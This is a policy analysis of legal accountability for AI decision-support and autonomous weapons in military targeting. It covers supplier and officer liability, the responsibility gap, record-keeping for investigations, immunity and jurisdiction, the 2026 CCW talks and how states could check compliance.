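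### The supplier

A company's engineers could be guilty of aiding a war crime, but the legal tests are demanding. The prosecutor would have to prove that a crime occurred, identify which engineers contributed to it, and show that their work had a substantial effect on it. If they finished that work before the war began, connecting it to the conflict might also be hard. The Rome Statute further requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Selling software that displays an old record does not meet that test, even if the seller knew that users might misread it. The case would be somewhat stronger against an engineer who changed the targeting settings while working in the headquarters during the war, because the link to the strike would be much closer.

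The sentence in the vendor's manual divides duties between the vendor and its customer. It can't release the state from the duty to verify, and it would not protect an engineer who knowingly helped with a crime. It matters mainly as evidence, and in the barracks case it mostly counts against the force, because the force had written notice that nobody else was checking the data. Bo says that such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag the age of data. In her view, failing to set them up properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

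The line in the manual would protect the vendor less if the product encouraged the mistake. Suppose the approval screen showed a green tick marked "validated" beside the ten-year-old record, and the vendor's trials had shown that officers took this to mean someone had checked the date. The residents' families could argue that the product was defective and that the line in the manual did not correct the misleading screen. They would have to prove the defect and show that the strike would probably not have happened without it.

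In 1992 a US federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The families had sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. The court held that American law did not allow such claims over combat against either the government or the companies. A suit over targeting software would probably face the same obstacle in an American court.

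### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could kill people without anyone who could justly be held responsible. He imagined a weapon that learns from experience, makes its own choices and kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and they could not predict everything it would learn. The commander did not order the killings and could not control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

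Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument that when machines, developers and operators share a decision, nobody can definitively be held responsible.

With decision support, a person always signs off on the strike, but the same gap in responsibility appears whenever that person contributes only a signature. In the barracks case, the officer could have opened the file, so it is fair to blame the officer at least in part. If the software had provided no file, and the officer had no other way to learn the record's age, the officer would have had as little control over the mistake as Sparrow's commander. Everybody else could still have blamed the officer for signing.

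Blanchard and Bruun identify two reasons why this could happen with decision support. One is the "many hands" problem, in which a result depends on the choices of many people at different stages. The other is that people may be unable to explain why complex software produced a particular output. Because forces use decision support throughout the targeting cycle, the origin of a decision can become unclear long before anyone approves a strike.

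Defenders of existing law reply that state and command responsibility already cover these cases. State responsibility does, since a claimant in the barracks case can succeed without identifying a guilty individual. But command responsibility covers them only partly, because if everyone in the chain was merely careless, there may be no crime for a commander to prevent. This leaves a gap in criminal punishment for careless killing in war, which predates AI. The Rome Statute's drafters accepted this gap when they left out the duty to take precautions.

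Others think the real gap lies in evidence and political will. Their best example is from 2015, two years before Project Maven began, when American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military's own inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the strikes war crimes, on the grounds that the term typically applies to intentional acts. Kumar describes the discipline that followed as minimal. She reports that American inquiries into other strikes, from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in Syria in 2019, also looked at rules of engagement without investigating possible war crimes.

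This history shows that a clear chain of human decisions does not guarantee accountability, but AI could still make accountability harder to achieve. If software divides what used to be one analyst's work among a database team, a vendor, an operator and an approving officer, each of them may know too little to be reckless. Rona adds that people who are not easily held accountable have less incentive to avoid mistakes.

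Governments could close part of the gap by making some negligent attacks criminal, as some states already do. But prosecutors would probably start with the person whose carelessness is easiest to prove, who may not be the person most at fault. Compensation from the state and discipline at every level that contributed would fit the barracks case better than a prison sentence for one officer.

### When the last approver takes the blame

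The officer's approval is easier to trace than the ten-year failure to update a record, because the approval was a single act by a named person at a known time, while the failure involved dozens of people, most of whom have probably changed jobs. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the officer's position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

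The phrase "human error" can have the same effect. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) objects to American officials describing the Minab strike this way, because the phrase separates the final decision from the collection, analysis and classification that shaped it.

Investigators could ask what other competent officers would have done in the same position. If nine out of ten trained officers with the same screen, orders and deadline would also have approved the barracks, disciplining this one would do little to prevent the next mistake. The officer's own conduct explains much more of the mistake if nine out of ten would have opened the file. An officer working alone could not have read every file properly under the general's deadline, because approving 200 targets in an eight-hour shift leaves less than two and a half minutes for each.

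None of this clears the officer, who had access to the file and could have opened it in seconds. The officer could also have told the general that the unit could not check 200 targets by the deadline. But an inquiry that examined only the officer's conduct would leave the record system, the approval screen and the deadline unchanged.

### Records that make responsibility provable

Each legal test depends on facts that may exist only in the force's computers.

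| Record | What it would show in the barracks case | Whose responsibility it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | The record was ten years old, and newer images were available | The state's |
| Software and model version, with settings | Whether a warning about old data existed and was switched on | The commander's and the supplier's |
| The recommendation exactly as displayed | Whether the officer could see the date without opening the file | The officer's and the supplier's |
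| Files opened and time spent | The officer never opened the file, and how many others were waiting | The officer's and the commander's |
| Reasons for approval, written at the time | What the officer believed about the building | The officer's |
| Orders and warnings, with recipients | The general had read about the old records | The commander's |

The force has to save the recommendation itself, because a language model can give a different answer when run again. It should also keep the version of the model that made the recommendation, so that investigators can test whether the same input tends to produce the same mistake. The officer's reasons are useful only if they are specific. Investigators can check a reason such as "barracks, vehicles visible in yesterday's image", but they learn almost nothing about what the officer believed from "Meets targeting criteria" pasted into 200 files.

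Time logs are easy to misread. An officer who spent twenty seconds on a file might not have looked at the evidence, or an analyst might have explained it in person ten minutes earlier. A file might have stayed open for half an hour because the officer had left the desk. Investigators would have to compare the log with what the officer opened and what other people remember.

Software could make it easier to trace responsibility for a strike than it was with paper and telephones. According to SIPRI, the United States has argued that autonomous weapons could help with investigating incidents, and Britain told UN talks in 2018 that fielding any capability should leave an auditable trail of who took the decisions. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, a kind of shared ledger in which later changes are easy to detect. That would make it harder to delete an embarrassing entry, but it would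 not help if nobody had recorded the information. The record-keeping rules in the draft US defence bill would address that problem, if they cover decision support.

AI agents will need more than ordinary access logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority behind that permission was valid. If an agent had chosen the barracks, the log would have to connect the search to a named person's order and to the limits that person set.

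Good records can also protect people, for instance by showing that the officer asked for a new image and a superior refused. Because they can incriminate senior officers too, somebody outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

### Secrecy, immunity and jurisdiction

Even perfect records are of little use to people who can't see them. According to SIPRI, states rarely share details of how they investigate their own forces, and outside investigators depend on a state's cooperation unless a binding UN Security Council decision backs them. The United States could veto such a decision. A vendor may also claim that its models and test results are trade secrets. The Pentagon's Minab inquiry is administrative, conducted under Army Regulation 15-6 and led by a general from outside the chain of command involved. It can establish facts and recommend action, but Kumar says it cannot by itself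 meet the government's duties to prosecute crimes and make reparation.

Immunity is a further barrier. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that a state is immune from lawsuits in another state's courts over what its armed forces did during an armed conflict. That ruling is likely to obstruct Iran's lawsuits in Europe over Minab. Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are also immune from prosecution in foreign national courts, even for war crimes. Whether defence ministers have the same immunity is less settled. Ordinary soldiers are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but not for war crimes.

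An international court usually needs the consent of a state involved to hear a case. Iran's case over the airliner relied partly on a 1955 treaty with the United States that allowed either side to go to the International Court of Justice. The United States ended that treaty after giving notice in 2018, so Iran can't use it to bring a case over Minab.

Rona writes that the ICC would lack jurisdiction over the school strike because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. That is correct for now, but Iran could, without joining, file a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. The ICC could then investigate Americans for the strike, but it could also investigate Iranian officials for the crackdown on protesters, which gives Iran a strong reason to hesitate. For Gaza, the court bases its jurisdiction on Palestine's membership. Israel, which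 is not a member, disputes that jurisdiction.

National courts could act later. Some countries can prosecute war crimes committed anywhere, so suspects might be arrested when they travel. Rona sees no prospect of the United States prosecuting under the present administration, but he notes that the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty when a crime causes death, and that American law sets no time limit on prosecuting crimes punishable by death. A future administration could therefore bring charges unless a president had already pardoned the suspects. Prosecutors would need the software, logs and target file as they were on the day of the strike, and would depend on the armed forces having kept them.

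## International negotiations and what they leave out

International rules could require states to keep the records that investigators need, or could restrict targeting software directly. States have been discussing military AI at the UN for more than a decade, but mostly autonomous weapons, and under a treaty whose members must all agree to any change.

### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

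The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. At the review conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing this. All four could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to join it. But they still had a reason to object, because a widely accepted protocol can influence customary law and put political pressure on states outside it.

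The best argument for consensus is that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that build them. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the CCW the only optimal forum, partly because its talks include all the key states that research and use these weapons. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated outside the CCW and secured treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

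The members held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding, so opponents of a treaty could help draft the text.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

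The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the contents at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirm that IHL applies to them and set out related prohibitions. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with IHL, and specify how people exercise them. They also list measures on responsibility and ways to reduce risk at each stage of a system's life. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is not binding.

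A July draft called for "human judgement and control" and gave four specific measures for putting them into practice, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In September, both the chair and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgement". If the adopted text uses that order, "human" describes only the judgement, and a state could argue that limits programmed into the weapon supply the control. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye also stated for the record that these terms create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. In its view, a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

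Another change concerned understanding. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft required only that it be possible. The adopted text likewise requires that the use and anticipated effects of these systems "can be understood". A force could arguably meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the officer on duty had not read it.

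The July draft would have required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits all four requirements, along with references to ethics and to design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The loss of traceability matters most for accountability, because that requirement could have become a duty to keep logs. Omitting design also makes it harder to argue that the text covers an interface that hides evidence from its user.

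The ICRC had already found two gaps in the July draft. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a military objective only while it is carrying soldiers, and a weapon programmed to attack it might not detect the change. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the programming and the strike.

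### The November conference and the missing treaty

Support for negotiations had grown by the Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members in favour in August. By September there were 70, or 55 per cent of the membership. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

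The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The members chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, citing Swiss public radio and television. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, the Turkish outlet A News reports. The members have therefore not yet agreed that the instrument will be binding. Unless the consensus rule changes, one state could block a decision in 2028 too.

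Russia had said at the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody had given a convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States also prefers national guidelines, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. The United States (2020) had earlier given one reason for preferring rules on use to rules on types of weapon. Under American definitions, the same tank-hunting missile is semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a particular tank before firing, but autonomous if it loiters over an area and finds a tank itself.

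Austria replied that states need legal clarity, and that many separate national interpretations would undermine the law. It warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle none of the open questions. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations argue that the matter is urgent because armed forces are reportedly already using autonomous weapons. According to another A News report, the ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity and again called for binding bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

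Russia is right that autonomous weapons are already subject to IHL, but states disagree about what IHL requires of the people who use them. If each state decides this for itself, two armies can use the same weapon in the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether they are complying with it. An agreed text, even a non-binding one, would at least give critics a common standard.

Supporters could still turn to the UN General Assembly. A 2025 Assembly resolution called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but the Assembly can't make the major military powers join a treaty.

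### Applying the definition to targeting software

In a working paper, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes the chair's draft definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the ...". The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) has almost the same wording.

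The software that ranked a house third on a list of 40 targets identified the house as a command post and arguably took part in selecting it. But the software has no weapon, so it can't engage anything, and an officer has to approve the strike. Both points put it outside the definition, however much the officer relied on it.

The result is less certain when the software can send orders to a weapon. Before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. No delegation disputed this when he invited comments.

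| System (illustrative) | Can it engage a target? | Can it do so without an operator? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets and an officer passes the order to a crew | No | No | Outside |
| Software ranks targets and an officer's click sends a drone to attack one | Yes, through the drone | No, if nobody can bypass the click | Outside |
| The same system has a setting that skips the click, but staff leave it off | Yes | Yes | Probably inside |
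| A drone attacks any missile launcher it finds in an area | Yes | Yes | Inside |

On this reading, the definition also seems to cover the American tank-hunting missile even when its operator picks the tank, because the missile can find one on its own.

Another case depends on an exception for "a specific group of targets". The chair said this means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the officer approves all 40 targets with one click and linked drones attack them, a state could say that the officer chose the group. But the chair's words support the opposite conclusion if the officer merely accepted a list that the software had compiled.

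The definition sets no minimum for what the person giving approval must know. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a two-line summary still counts as intervening, so a system can qualify as decision support under the definition even if Blanchard and Bruun would call it autonomous in practice.

### Whether a treaty should include decision support

One argument for including software that proposes targets is that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could miss most strikes that involve AI. If a force makes 340 strikes a day, 10 by autonomous drones and 330 by crews against targets that software proposed, the treaty would add no protection for people near 97 per cent of the strikes. It would also reward a state for adding an approval button that changes nothing. The ICRC (2026) is also concerned about this wider use and warns in a position paper that bringing AI into targeting processes risks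 eroding the limits that IHL already sets.

There are also good reasons to keep the subjects apart. Limits on how long and over what area a weapon may search have little relevance to software that ranks a list. "Decision support" also covers translation, maps and supply planning, and a treaty that regulated all of them would be very hard to apply. An officer who approves a particular house as a target already has a duty to verify it, whereas once an autonomous weapon is searching for a target, it is possible that nobody will look at that target again. States guard their intelligence methods closely, so adding targeting software to the CCW talks would give opponents another reason to block the talks.

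Separate rules seem better, with one addition to the CCW text. The text could state that a person's intervention counts only if that person can see the evidence and has the time and power to stop the attack. Nominal approval would no longer exclude a system from the definition, and the change would not affect software that searches archives. Rules for genuine decision support would have to come from a forum with a broader remit.

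### The forums that cover military AI more widely

The UN General Assembly began work on AI in the military domain with resolution 79/239 in December 2024. More than 150 states voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, with a particular focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, so it clearly covers decision support. A second resolution, 80/58, led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) welcomes the broader scope, because autonomous weapons are only a narrow part of military AI. So far, states have exchanged views but have not agreed any rules of conduct. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the talks could grow into a permanent forum, but expects the great powers to be reluctant.

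A smaller group of states meets at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that about 60 states endorsed, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The summit texts cover military AI in general, including decision support. They affirm human responsibility and call for testing and training, but they are not binding.

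The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit. Close to 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It explicitly covers decision support systems, and its commitments apply well to targeting software. Endorsing states say they should train staff to avoid automation bias, use data sources and design methods that people can audit, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, so a state that ignored these commitments would risk little more than criticism.

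### What each kind of instrument could require

A SIPRI researcher argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have options other than agreeing a treaty or doing nothing. Four kinds of instrument could cover targeting software.

| Instrument | What it could require | Who could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Minimum evidence for each target, and records kept for investigators | International inspectors, if states admit them | One state can block it in the CCW, and major powers can stay out of it elsewhere |
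| Interpretive guidance on IHL | No new duties, but a detailed account of what feasible verification means | Courts and inquiries, one strike at a time | States may reject the interpretation |
| Shared technical standard | A common log format, visible data ages and tests on protected sites | Laboratories with security clearance | Certifies the software, not how staff use it |
| National policy | Any of these, as well as limits on each reviewer's workload | National auditors, inspectors and legislators | The government can usually change or waive it |

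In March, UNIDIR presented a field manual on autonomous weapons that applies IHL to realistic scenarios, according to the programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. A similar manual for decision support could include a scenario with a ten-year-old target record and have readers work out what a reasonable commander would check. Such guidance does not need a new treaty, but it can't settle a dispute between states that interpret the law differently. In 2021, when Portugal suggested compiling existing law on autonomous weapons, other states objected that merely taking stock did not match the urgency of the problem.

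Technical standards can be more precise. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) records that Brazil submitted a paper to the group on using a standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, to build confidence between states. A standard for targeting software could require every recommendation to carry the date of its oldest source, and national policy could then make compliance a condition of purchase. The UNODA programme also describes a SIPRI report on military procurement, the stage at which buyers specify how people and machines will work together and can still insist on logs or a better screen.

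### Checking compliance when the software is secret

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a targeting program requires an officer's approval. A technician can change that setting in seconds and restore it before a visit. States also resist opening their systems. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the expert group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

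Inspectors can learn a good deal without either. They could run the software on images its developers have never seen and record how often it labels clinics and schools as military. The state might give them a more cautious version than the one it uses in war, so inspectors would also need a way to find out which version was used in each strike.

A digital fingerprint would help with this. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. After each strike, the force could send an outside body the fingerprint of its record, which would include the software version, without revealing the contents. If a strike later came under investigation, inspectors with clearance could read the record and recompute its fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it. They could also compare totals, so a force that attacked 340 targets but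 deposited 300 fingerprints would have to explain the other 40. As with a digital signature, a match would not prove that the original entries were true.

Inspectors could check a random sample of strike records instead of reading them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records show no human review. If inspectors choose 60 records at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. This works only if the state cannot choose the sample or leave strikes out of the archive.

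The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspecting secret sites. Under its rules on "managed access", a state may cover sensitive displays and log off computers during an inspection, but must still try to show that it is complying. Inspectors of targeting software would face a harder task because they need to examine the computers themselves. A state could show them the approval log and hide the source of an intercept. But some records would reveal secrets however much the state removed.

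Duties are easier to enforce when the evidence exists outside the military's computer systems. The UN mission on Iran reached its finding on Minab without American cooperation or access to Maven. A rule requiring forces to check a recent image before attacking a fixed site could work the same way. Investigators could buy a commercial image from the week before the strike and see what such a check would have shown.
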